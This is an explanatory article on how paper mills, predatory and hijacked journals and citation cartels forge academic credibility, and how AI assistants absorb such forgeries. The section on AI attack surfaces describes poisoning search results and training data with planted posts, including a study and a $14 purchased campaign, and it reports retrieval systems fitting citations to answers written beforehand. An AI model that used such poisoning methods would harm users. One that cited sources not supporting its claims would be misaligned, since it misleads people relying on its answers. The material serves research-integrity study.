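# Forged academic credibility signals and AI assistants

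## What are academic credibility signals, and where do AI assistants meet them?

Academic credibility signals are marks that readers take as evidence that research is sound, such as the name of the journal, the number of later papers that cite it, and the university its authors work for. They matter because almost nobody who uses a research finding can repeat the work behind it. A doctor who reads that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, looks at where the trial was published and who ran it. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship on them, make money by forging these signals. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now draw on the same literature to answer questions, so they encounter forged signals as well as real ones.

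### How a paper earns trust

Authors normally send a manuscript to a journal, where an editor decides whether to consider it and, if so, asks a few outside specialists for their opinion, a process called peer review. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, describes peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the editorial staff, and notes that its value is widely debated. A peer-reviewed journal doesn't have to send every manuscript out for review, and its editor may overrule the reviewers. Reviews stay confidential unless the reviewer and author agree to publish them, so for most papers a reader can see that the journal calls itself peer-reviewed but can't read the reviews.

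Predatory journals exploit that gap. They charge authors to publish but provide little or no real review, and some choose names similar to those of respected journals. Some also falsely claim to belong to ICMJE, which is easy to check because ICMJE publishes a member list.

Authors can also post a paper online before peer review, or without it. Such a paper is called a preprint. Much honest work in physics and computer science circulates this way, but a preprint has a title, an abstract, affiliations and references like any journal article, so a hurried reader may mistake it for one.

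The next mark is indexing, which means a scholarly database lists the paper. Its value depends on the database. For Web of Science, a commercial index, Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* lists 24 criteria for quality and four for citation impact. In-house editors check, among other things, that the publisher has a verifiable physical address, that the editorial board's publication records fit the journal's subject, and that the articles show no signs of poor review, such as irrelevant citations. These checks are a real filter, but they assess whole journals, and Clarivate does not aim to enforce ethical or plagiarism standards through them.

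PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature, filters less than its reputation suggests. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Disclaimer*, the library selects publications but does not judge individual articles, and it relies on publishers to report problems. Some papers are included because a research funder requires their deposit, even if the journal has not met the library's standards. PubMed also includes some preprints.

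Google Scholar uses software where the others use editors. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* advise an individual author to upload a PDF with the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a section headed "References" at the end. The search robots should normally find it within several weeks. Other software then extracts the references, and nobody corrects them by hand. A document laid out to look like a paper therefore meets most of the criteria that software can check.

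Many papers also carry a DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent link that keeps working when a publisher moves its website. Crossref, a non-profit organisation, runs the largest registry of scholarly DOIs, with some 170 million registered objects. Korzec, in *Scholarly records in Crossref*, stresses that a DOI is not a marker of quality; preprints and grants have them as well. Crossref gives each member organisation a prefix, and the member assigns the rest of the identifier and describes the paper. Crossref deliberately makes joining easy. Its *ISR part two* (2022) reports 2,322 new members in a year against 39 declined applications, 34 of which came in effect from one organisation that Crossref had already expelled. Crossref reasons that it lacks the expertise to judge content, and that open records give others the evidence to do so. This is a fair defence, though it leaves the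 judging to others. In September 2022 Crossref expelled a member that had been registering DOIs for journals under the serial numbers of similarly named publications. Crossref's *PIDs in research infrastructure policy* (2026) also warns policymakers about fake DOI organisations outside the official system.

Evaluators count citations more eagerly than any other credibility signal. A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it in their references. The journal impact factor is, roughly, the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. ICMJE calls it "widely misused" as a proxy for the quality of research. Anyone can look up a citation count, but few people read the citing papers to find out whether they used the result, disputed it or had nothing to do with it.

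Publishers have traditionally asked for little proof that an author is who the manuscript claims. Often a working email address was enough, according to *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, a 2024 report from STM, the publishers' trade association. Many researchers now also have an ORCID iD, a personal identifier meant to tell apart people with the same name. Anyone in the research community can register and fill in their own jobs and publications, but ORCID (2022) explains that each record shows whether an entry came from the researcher or from a member organisation, such as a university confirming a post. An affiliation added by the university is much better evidence than the iD alone, which proves very little. STM's working group proposed a framework for verifying identities in March 2025. A year later, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*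 (2026), one of its members still described the tools that catch plagiarism and doctored images as "downstream of a bigger problem", the integrity of researchers' identities.

When the process fails, the remedy is retraction, a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Small errors get a correction instead, and an editor can publish an expression of concern when a concern is credible but unresolved. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on these decisions. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE rewrote its guidelines in 2025, and the grounds for retraction now include paper mills, identity theft and fictitious authorship. Under the guidelines, notices should appear "as soon as possible", but there is no set deadline. Publishers can take many months to publish a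 notice after the decision, and some take years to open an investigation.

Anyone can check for a retraction if they search the right database. In 2023 Crossref took over the database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. Crossref's own records then held about 14,000 retractions and the acquired database held 43,000, for a total of around 50,000 after removing duplicates. A search of Crossref's records alone would therefore have missed most of them. By February 2026 the database had passed 63,000 retractions, with a record of more than 10,000 in 2023, according to TU Hamburg University Library (2026).

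Finding no retraction is much weaker evidence than finding one. The blog post *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts retractions at 0.02 to 0.04% of all articles, and at around 0.2% at today's yearly rate. It compares these figures with estimates that 40 to over 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. That range is disputable, and many unreliable papers are not fraudulent. But even if only 2% of current papers were fraudulent, journals would be retracting about one in ten of the papers they should.

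### How assistants take in text

A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, it predicts the next fragment of a word in a stretch of text, and the training process adjusts its numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. Developers repeat this over a large part of the public web, books and research papers, then train the model further to answer questions helpfully. The resulting model holds a great deal of factual knowledge, but nothing reliably ties a claim to the page it came from, and a journal's name is processed as text like everything else. If a publisher retracts a paper after training, the model's numbers stay the same.

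Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step, so the model writes from documents it has just received as well as from its training. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-search services do this. Suppose a user asks whether magnesium helps people sleep.

1. The system rewrites the question into search queries.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages.
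3. A second program, the reranker, scores the candidates and keeps the best.
4. The language model reads the selected passages and composes an answer with citations.

An older search engine would have shown the user a list of links to compare, but an AI assistant shows a finished answer, so the user depends more on how the system scores sources. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) observes that retrieval models tend to favour semantic relevance, or how closely a passage matches the meaning of the question, and often overlook scientific rigour. A worthless paper about magnesium and sleep can therefore score highly for a question on that topic.

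A research agent runs the same kind of search in a loop. It breaks a question into parts, searches, reads, decides what to look for next, and writes a report after many rounds. Each source can shape later searches, so an agent that picks up an invented term from one fake paper may search for that term, and the pages it finds will mostly repeat it. The loop also has an advantage, because an agent can use a step to look up a DOI or a retraction notice if its developers have given it the tools and it uses them.

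### Where a forged signal can get in

In security engineering, a system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can feed something into it and so change what it does. An AI assistant's attack surface for forged scholarship has three parts: the training data, the documents that a search retrieves, and the user's prompt.

A forger trying to influence an assistant through its training data can choose what a document contains and how many copies of it, or papers repeating its claims, are online. But the forger can't control whether a developer collects those pages, whether a quality filter removes them, or how much they count among trillions of words. This route is slow and uncertain, but its effects are hard to undo because nobody can delete a sentence from a trained model as they would from a database.

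Retrieval gives the forger quicker results and more to work with: the wording, layout, bibliographic details, site and date. Liu and colleagues tested what an ordinary person with no special access could achieve. They invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted articles about it on public platforms that AI-search services already cited often. Eight of ten services cited the posts within seven days. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In matched comparisons, one article on a favoured platform appeared sooner than articles on less favoured platforms, which needed at least 20 posts. A self-hosted blog remained uncited after 40.

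These were web posts rather than journal articles, and no other sources competed with them because the concept was invented. Someone who wanted to overturn a settled medical finding would have to outrank the genuine papers on it, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method can steer arbitrary answers. They do establish that a forger does not need to break into a system. Earlier research on corpus poisoning assumed that an attacker could write directly into the collection of documents being searched, and work on indirect prompt injection assumed that a page contained hidden instructions to the model. A fake paper requires neither direct access nor hidden instructions, because it enters as ordinary evidence.

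The user's prompt is the narrowest route for forged signals, because an outside forger can use it only if the user has already come across the forgery and believed it. Users can also invent a source on purpose. When a user pastes an abstract, uploads a PDF or writes that a claim comes from a certain journal, the assistant receives that text whatever its origin. A forgery needs very little material. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models using claims with citations that consisted of an author's name, a venue and a year. Unless the assistant also searches, it can check these details only against its training.

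Most forged scholarship is meant for people such as hiring committees, not for AI assistants. Paper mill customers want a degree, a post or a promotion. If an assistant later repeats a paper's false result about a cancer gene, the buyer didn't intend that and may not know what the paper claims. A deliberate attacker starts with the answer they want the assistant to give. Liu and colleagues bought such an attack for $14. The vendor, one of many firms that sell visibility in AI answers, published 13 posts on a fabricated research topic, and one AI-search service cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such orders succeed. Researchers have also planted fakes as tests, including the invented disease bixonimania. The two kinds of forgery are likely to look different. Career fraud is plentiful, covers many subjects and is designed to satisfy editors,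 whereas an attacker can write a few documents to match one question.

### Four ways for a source to be bad

The source may not exist. A person or language model may have fabricated the reference, giving it a plausible title and perhaps the name of a real researcher. Searching for the title or DOI usually exposes the fabrication, though a failed search is not quite proof. There is no central store of DOI records, as Crossref points out, and a paper registered with one agency will not turn up in another's systems.

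In other cases, the source exists but its publisher has retracted it. A public notice confirms the retraction, but the assistant may miss it if it was trained on the paper before the notice appeared or retrieved a copy that doesn't include it.

A fraudulent paper that nobody has caught is much harder to detect. Its DOI works, its journal may be genuine and well indexed, and no retraction database lists it, so quick lookups find nothing wrong. Any evidence of fraud has to come from the paper's contents or from patterns among its authors, references and citations.

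Finally, even without any forgery, a genuine and sound paper may not support the claim attached to it. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which commercial AI-search systems often produced unsupported or mismatched citations. Khurana and colleagues cite a possible reason from Dassen and colleagues (2026), who found that in up to 57% of cases, systems using retrieval wrote the answer first and fitted the citation to it afterwards. Checking the journal, authors and DOI doesn't catch this problem, because all of them are real. A person or program has to read the paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

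## How do paper mills and fake journals make research look genuine?

Paper mills mainly sell places in the author lists of papers that will appear in respectable venues. To do this, a mill has to produce a manuscript, find buyers for the author places, get the manuscript through review and publish it where a major index will list it. Each step adds a credibility signal, and many of these signals are genuine by the end, including the professor named on the first page.

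### Placing an order

Mills have to hide from publishers while staying easy for customers to find. *Hidden hydras* (Retraction Watch, 2024) therefore looked for them with searches a desperate scientist might try, such as "guaranteed journal acceptance". Many mills advertise openly in Telegram and WhatsApp groups. In *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (Berroir, 2026), Yagmur Ozturk, a researcher who has studied these groups, says some mills run websites much like those for holiday rentals, where the customer picks a conference date and sees a list of papers for sale. Mills also offer discounts for buying several papers at once and send their customers New Year greetings.

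For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 adverts from seven mills in seven countries. The median asking price was $788 for the first author's place and $420 for the fifth. First-author prices ranged from $57 to $5,631, with the lowest in India and the highest generally from a mill in Russia. Four of the seven mills never named the journal, but they often gave its index and rank, such as "Scopus Q1". Scopus is a commercial index owned by Elsevier, and Q1 means the top quarter of its journals. About 12,000 of the adverts mentioned Scopus and 5,000 mentioned Web of Science, but only 21 mentioned PubMed or its core list, MEDLINE. Customers are evidently paying for publications in the indexes their universities count. The mills aren't a representative sample, because the researchers chose ones whose adverts were easy to collect.

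According to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), a Russian mill's typical offer listed the topic, the number of authorship places for sale, the price, the journal's index and rank, and an approximate publication date. The firm disclosed the journal's title only after payment. By March 2022 it claimed on its website to have sold 5,961 places. The places it offered between 2019 and 2021 brought in $6.5 million, according to a Nature investigation quoted in infoDOCKET's *Report authorship for sale nature investigates how paper mills work* (2025). That figure comes from Anna Abalkina of Freie Universität Berlin, who conservatively estimates that the whole industry earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*,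 cite a figure of tens of millions. Abalkina also co-wrote *BuyTheBy* and several other leading studies of the trade, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests.

It's hard to tell how often mills publish the papers they advertise. Nature's journalists checked more than 600 adverts for around 400 articles and found 53 published papers with matching titles, only five of them retracted, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*. The mills may have published more of the articles than this. As Richardson and colleagues point out, mills change the wording between advert and publication to protect their clients, and the paper often appears in a different venue from the one advertised. One Russian mill noticed that researchers were watching its site and added 17,763 fake contracts, using titles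 derived from published papers.

### Writing the paper

The manuscript has to look like a research article, with an abstract, methods, figures and references in the usual places. Scancar and colleagues think mills probably work from templates, ready-made sentences in which only the specialist terms change. A paper about one gene in liver cancer can then quickly become a paper about another gene in stomach cancer. Other manuscripts are copies. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner examined a large European mill known as Tanu.pro and found some translated plagiarism, which is text copied from a paper in another language. Software that compares wording can easily miss this kind of copying.

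Laboratory papers often include photographs of cells or of protein bands on a gel, which readers take as proof that somebody did the experiment. A mill can reuse the same pictures in many papers under different labels. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for mass production by tracing reused images. They started from reports on PubPeer, a website where readers post problems with published papers, and linked any two papers that shared an image. After dropping small clusters, they had 2,213 papers joined by 4,188 links in 20 separate networks. The largest network had 622 papers.

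Closely linked papers in these networks came overwhelmingly from the same few publishers and years. That pattern fits a business that makes papers in batches from a fixed stock of images and places each batch where it can get papers accepted. A dishonest scientist who occasionally copied published images would not produce it. Publishers had retracted only 34.1% of the papers, even though a picture can't truthfully show two different experiments. The method covers only fields that publish such images, and only duplicates that a volunteer has already spotted.

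A mill can use a respected public dataset instead of faking data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for example, records hundreds of variables from interviews and examinations of thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* argues that such data give a paper "instant credibility". The mill only has to correlate variables until some pair looks significant. With 300 variables, there are 44,850 pairs to try, and even if none were related, around 2,200 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The resulting paper is misleading because it leaves out the thousands of other comparisons, but its data are real and its calculation may be correct, so a reader who checks them may find nothing wrong.

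### Filling the author list

Paper mills also make research look genuine by selling author places to real people at real institutions. Abalkina and Kleiner traced the paper mill Tanu.pro through the email addresses it created to submit papers. The country domains of these addresses often didn't match the authors' affiliations. They found 1,517 papers in 380 journals, with more than 4,500 co-authors at over 460 universities. They then compared 77 of these papers with 77 that matched them in journal, year and number of authors but showed no signs of coming from a mill. In the Tanu.pro group, 44% of authors held senior posts such as professor or head of department, compared with 30% in the other group. A senior author is therefore weak evidence that a paper wasn't bought. A suspicious email address isn't proof of fraud either, and 20 of the 77 Tanu.pro papers didn't meet the grounds for retraction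 in the COPE guidelines of the time.

Paper mills can't easily fake a history of collaboration between authors. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, reason that people who buy places on the same paper have no other connection, so they are unlikely to publish together again. Members of genuine research groups usually publish together more than once. But some mills recruit within a single country or region, which makes their author lists look more natural than lists spread over four continents.

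### Getting through review

The "peer-reviewed" label depends on a few people, whom a mill can invent, recruit or pay. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, and some Tanu.pro submissions listed fake ones. For Better Science's *Welcome agent cooperate with us* (2024) describes a firm that advertised on Facebook for current and guest editors, and for reviewers at $5 a review. The firm's website named around 150 journals as collaborators, with many repeats, but the list is advertising and may be partly invented. To seem suitable, the people it recruits need a university email address and publications, which a mill can sell them.

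Editors are more valuable to paper mills than reviewers because they decide which papers to accept. Richardson and colleagues, in *BuyTheBy*, cite a 2024 investigation in which a mill offered one editor $3,000 for every paper accepted. Mills can also gain control over many papers at once through special issues, which are themed collections put together by a guest editor. George Washington University summarises an investigation by Science that found mills organising whole special issues themselves. The university's summary also describes a broker, Tamjeed Publishing, that linked mills with several editors at Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley had bought. Wiley later retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals.

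Richardson and colleagues searched systematically for such editors at PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. The researchers counted how many articles each of 18,329 editors had accepted, then calculated how many retractions each editor would have had by chance, given the retraction rate in the years when that editor was active. They did the same for papers with comments on PubPeer. After correcting for the number of editors tested, they flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its retracted articles.

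More than half of the flagged editors had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group of editors, based in four countries and active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE lets authors recommend an editor, which would make this easy. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, and its retraction notices use nearly identical wording about authorship, competing interests and peer review. At ten Hindawi journals, the same test flagged 53 editors for retractions.

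The 30% figure partly follows from the method. Editors selected for having many retractions are bound to account for a large share of them, and a publisher that catches one suspicious editor will probably check that editor's other papers. The way the group handled one another's work is better evidence of collusion, but it doesn't show that anybody paid. Richardson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the group involved a commercial mill or an informal network of colleagues doing favours.

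Conferences can be easier for paper mills to get into than journals, because outside organisers often run the review and the publisher may see only the final versions. In parts of computer science, conferences carry as much prestige as journals, and their proceedings appear in Scopus. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 sale offers from over 200 social media channels and compared the titles with papers in proceedings published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They found 1,720 of the offered papers in the proceedings of 286 conferences. At one conference, 23.51% of the papers had been up for sale. Ozturk, a co-author, told Berroir that the team had expected to find about a hundred offers, and that the number of published matches had reached 2,062 by September 2026.

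A public offer to sell places on a paper is much stronger evidence than a suspicious writing style, though it doesn't show which authors paid. Ozturk said the papers look serious from a distance, but a closer look reveals generic text, uninformative charts and references on unrelated subjects. Most of the offers targeted researchers in India, and 22% of the papers had authors from one Indian university that requires publications for a doctorate. The study covered only offers in English, so it can't show how India compares with countries such as China. IEEE is investigating, but as of September it had not retracted any papers because of the study.

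### Keeping an indexed journal on offer

Many universities only credit publications listed in Scopus or Web of Science, so a mill that can place papers in an indexed journal has a valuable service to sell, until the index drops the journal. Honest authors also turn away from journals that lose their indexing. According to the Swiss magazine Horizons, Abalkina observed that submissions to the large publisher MDPI fell markedly after several of its journals lost their indexing in 2023 and 2024.

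Richardson and colleagues tracked how one broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), responded when Scopus dropped journals it listed. ARDA's website listed the journals in which it said it could guarantee publication, and the researchers reconstructed the list's history from archived copies. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024 and included 188 different titles over that period. Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of titles that Scopus had recently dropped and soon replaced them with others, a practice the researchers call "journal hopping".

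A journal on HIV and AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals that the team examined fully, between 34% and 98.7% of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject. Anyone who read the journal's name alongside the article's title would have noticed the mismatch, but an index entry records the journal's name with no check against the title.

Scopus and Web of Science each drop around a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. Articles from a dropped journal remain in some scholarly databases, and a search engine or a company collecting training data can still find them.

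### Predatory and hijacked journals

Some mills and authors avoid having to find a cooperative editor by using a predatory journal. Such a journal operates under its own name and can have a genuine serial number and genuine DOIs. Because its income comes from authors' fees, it has little reason to remove papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) mentions researchers who tried and failed to get predatory publishers to retract plagiarised copies of their work. The lack of a retraction is therefore even weaker evidence that a paper is sound than it would be at an ordinary journal.

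A predatory journal is less attractive to customers because a good index may refuse it. Hijackers get round this by stealing the identity of a journal that an index has already accepted. The simpler of the two methods Abalkina describes in *Journal hijacking* is to build a website for an existing journal and claim to be the original. This works best against journals that appear only in print, because the fake then becomes the journal's only visible presence online. The hijacker copies the title and the ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a serial publication. In the spreadsheet of hijacked journals kept by Retraction Watch (2022), for example, the clone of *Academy of Management Annals* has the same two ISSNs as the real journal, and only the web address differs. A search for either number would lead to a respected title and appear to confirm the fake.

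In the other method, the hijacker also takes over the journal's web address. The *Russian Law Journal* was a genuine journal that stopped publishing. When its domain expired, a fraudulent publisher registered it and set up a new site under the old name. Even a careful reader who followed a link to the journal's old address would have reached the fraudulent site. The site accepted hundreds of papers from many disciplines, and Web of Science later indexed them.

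Some hijackers also copy editorial boards from elsewhere, and some fill an archive of past issues with generated text or articles from other hijacked journals, so that a new site seems to have a history. Some use fake DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20, although every real DOI begins with 10. Others register real DOIs, but the Crossref record then shows the wrong publisher. Abalkina found that hijackers had compromised the Scopus entries of 67 journals since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus had indexed unauthorised papers, in 23 its homepage link led to the fake journal, and in 11 both had happened.

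Abalkina maintains the Hijacked Journal Checker with Retraction Watch. It began in May 2022 with just over 100 entries and now has more than 400, growing by 70 to 80 a year. Each entry is a website, and five of them are clones of one journal, the *Seybold Journal*. The list keeps expired sites because papers may still cite them. Abalkina believes that a clone with papers in Scopus can earn over $1 million within months, partly because paper mills supply it with customers. Papers from hijacked journals have also entered Google Scholar and the World Health Organization's COVID-19 database.

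Hijacked journals are far rarer than predatory ones but harder to catch with a lookup, because a list of approved journals will contain the stolen title. To detect the theft, a checker has to compare the exact web address or the DOI's registered publisher with the original journal's. Richardson and colleagues use "hijacked" more loosely, for once-legitimate journals that a mill has taken over completely, and they suspect this of 17 of ARDA's titles. Such a journal may have the correct web address as well as the correct title.

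### What text generators have changed

Text generators have made manuscripts easier to produce. Templates and public data had already reduced the work, and *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* warns that health data in AI-ready formats make it possible to automate a paper from start to finish. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by counting papers that named any of 36 health datasets in the title or abstract. They fitted a statistical forecast to the counts from 2014 to 2022 and compared it with the number of papers published from 2023 to 2025.

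The number of papers using each of nine datasets, including NHANES and UK Biobank, rose well above the forecast. Their combined total grew from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the trend predicted. The titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database that includes death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. Genomics papers, used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold and showed no such shift.

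Spick and colleagues see signs of paper mills in these numbers, but they counted papers without examining each one. Some of the excess must come from honest researchers who now work faster, and from datasets that have become easier to use. A weak paper that its author generated in an afternoon isn't a mill product either, because nobody sold it. This distinction matters less to a reader than to a university's disciplinary committee. Either way, thousands of extra papers appear each year on drug safety, diet and disease, and many of them probably report chance correlations.

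Generators can also invent authors. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on invented researchers in the academic record with names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. In November 2025 Federico Germani, who studies disinformation at the University of Zurich, found that the platform ResearchGate listed him as co-author of a manuscript he had never seen. He told Horizons that he could find no trace of the other authors and suspected, without proof, that a paper mill might be showing off its abilities to future customers.

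Paper mills might soon be able to sell correct mathematics papers. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, imagines a group that trains one AI system to pick out important questions and passes them to others that attempt proofs. Even a low success rate would yield papers to sell. The paper is a warning, not a report of an existing business, though AI systems have begun to settle well-known problems. A user who only wanted the theorem would not be harmed, because it would be correct even though the listed author had not produced it.

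### How much of the literature is affected

In the most quoted study of paper mill growth, Richardson and colleagues combined specialists' lists of suspected mill papers and counted the 32,786 papers by year of publication. The number doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of papers later retracted doubled every 3.3 years and the total number of scientific papers every 15. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase about a hundredfold in a decade, and scientific papers overall by about 60%.

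The specialists had mostly searched, by eye and with software, for similarities between papers that should have had nothing in common. Nobody has confirmed that every paper on the lists came from a mill. Publishers had retracted 28.7% of those that the team could match to a bibliographic database, and the rest are some mixture of fraudulent papers that haven't been retracted and genuine papers wrongly suspected. The lists also contain only the kinds of forgery that specialists know how to find. As more people searched with better tools, they would have found more papers even if the mills' output had stayed level, and Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may be older than it looks. The volume of adverts and the collapse at Hindawi make a real increase likely, but the 1.5-year figure describes the growth of detected papers, and projecting it far into the future would be rash.

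Estimates of the mills' share of the literature vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Social Science Space reports publishers' estimate that about 2% of submissions to most journals are fake. Scancar and colleagues cite a range of 2% to 46%, depending on the journal. Submissions are a poor guide to what gets published, because editors reject many of the fakes and a mill may send the same manuscript to several journals at once, each of which counts it.

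Common estimates are that 3% of published papers in biology and medicine come from mills, and that more than 400,000 suspected mill papers appeared over two decades, about twelve times as many as Richardson and colleagues collected. Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers, and it flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers. They calculate that around 30% of the flags would be wrong if one cancer paper in ten came from a mill, but they don't know the true share. The flagged share peaked in 2022. Since then, mills may have declined or switched to generated text that no longer resembles the old templates.

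A low retraction rate doesn't show that a publisher has few fake papers, because it may not have looked for them. Oppenlaender found that Hindawi had retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers and Elsevier about 4. The gap partly reflects how badly paper mills had penetrated Hindawi, but also how thoroughly its owner, Wiley, cleaned up afterwards.

Paper mills concentrate on particular subjects, so an average for all of science would be of limited use. Richardson and colleagues found that closely related fields within RNA biology had similar correction rates, between 1.5% and 2.5%. But retraction rates peaked at around 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer, compared with about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Scancar and colleagues' screen flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer and under 2% of those on supportive care for cancer patients. An AI assistant that answers questions on both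 subjects therefore draws on literatures with very different shares of flagged papers.

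## How are citations and scholarly reputations manufactured?

A published paper does little for its author's career if nobody cites it, so people now buy and sell citations as well as papers.

### What the numbers measure

A researcher's citation count depends on which documents a database includes. Google Scholar counts the references in almost anything online that looks like a paper, whereas Scopus counts only those in sources its selection board has approved.

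According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), a journal's impact factor released in June 2026 is the number of citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. The citation total includes citations to editorials and letters, even though these don't count as articles. Since 2025 Clarivate has left out citations to and from retracted papers, a change that affected 1% of journals, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

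Suppose a journal published 100 articles and reviews in 2023 and 2024 and received 150 citations to them in 2025. Its 2025 impact factor is 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5. If partner journals add another 90 citations that year, it rises to 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4, although the 100 papers are no better than before. Thirty papers could supply those 90 citations if each included three extra references to the journal's 2023 and 2024 papers.

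A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. A thousand more citations to the first paper would change nothing, so one very successful paper can't inflate the index. But five more citations, one to the fourth paper and four to the fifth, would raise it to 5. A citation seller who can choose which papers to cite can therefore raise a researcher's h-index with only a few references.

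### Self-citation, stacking and cartels

A journal can raise its own impact factor by publishing papers that cite its recent articles. Some self-citation is normal, especially in a field with few journals. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) therefore lists, for each offending journal, the share of citations that came from the journal itself and how far its rank moves when those citations are excluded. When the distortion is too large, Clarivate withholds the impact factor, which it calls suppression.

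Journals can keep their self-citation low by citing one another instead. Clarivate calls this citation stacking, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) uses the informal term, citation cartel. Clarivate suppressed 20 journals in 2018, 14 for self-citation and six for stacking. The total fell to three in 2022, then rose to 17 in 2024, partly because Clarivate had added 7,200 journals to its report, according to Retraction Watch (2024). In 2025 it was 20, including four for stacking. Clarivate says it doesn't presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing. These are only the cases extreme enough to distort a ranking. Finding less obvious groups takes software such as the CIDRE algorithm, which searches whole citation networks.

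Researchers who serve as a journal's reviewers and editors can also form citation cartels without the journal's consent. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations against a computer scientist who published more than 440 articles in ten years with over 1,000 co-authors and had received more than 23,000 citations by 2025. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined the editor details that publishers release with each article. She concluded that members of a network passed review assignments to one another and then insisted that authors cite the group's papers. Authors waiting for a decision have a reason to comply. The computer scientist categorically denies any coordination or pressure.

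Paper mills can run the same scheme with papers they have already sold. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026) reports on a study by the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues of 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. Their classifier flagged 4,085 papers as resembling retracted paper-mill articles. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, many of them from other flagged papers. The gap was widest in the first years after publication, which are the years that count toward a journal's impact factor. For one journal, Barnett's team estimated that flagged papers raised the two-year citation rate by 10 to 21% a year.

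According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), the suspect papers were cited unusually often but had few readers. Some of the citations may be honest, because mills choose fashionable subjects and the classifier wrongly flags some genuine work, but popular papers should also attract readers. If Barnett is right, a mill's customers get citations as part of the purchase.

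### Experiments on Google Scholar

Most of the direct evidence on bought and planted citations comes from Google Scholar, which is widely used and accepts almost any document. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, emailed over 30,000 academics at ten top-ranked universities, but only 574 replied. Most of them said they considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of that group took the numbers from Google Scholar. Those who replied may care about citations more than their colleagues do.

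By 2010, researchers had shown how little Google Scholar checks by making a fictitious scientist, Ike Antkare, one of the most cited in the world.

Ibrahim and colleagues invented an author at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news that cited only one another, and uploaded them to preprint servers. They could not open an account for the author on arXiv, the main server for physics and computer science, which requires an institutional email address or an endorsement. Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate accepted the papers. Google Scholar then credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the totals that 20 papers would have if each cited the other 19. It ranked the author 36th among researchers on fake news. Authorea deleted the account two weeks later, but the citations remained, so a cheat could delete the fake papers and still keep the citations.

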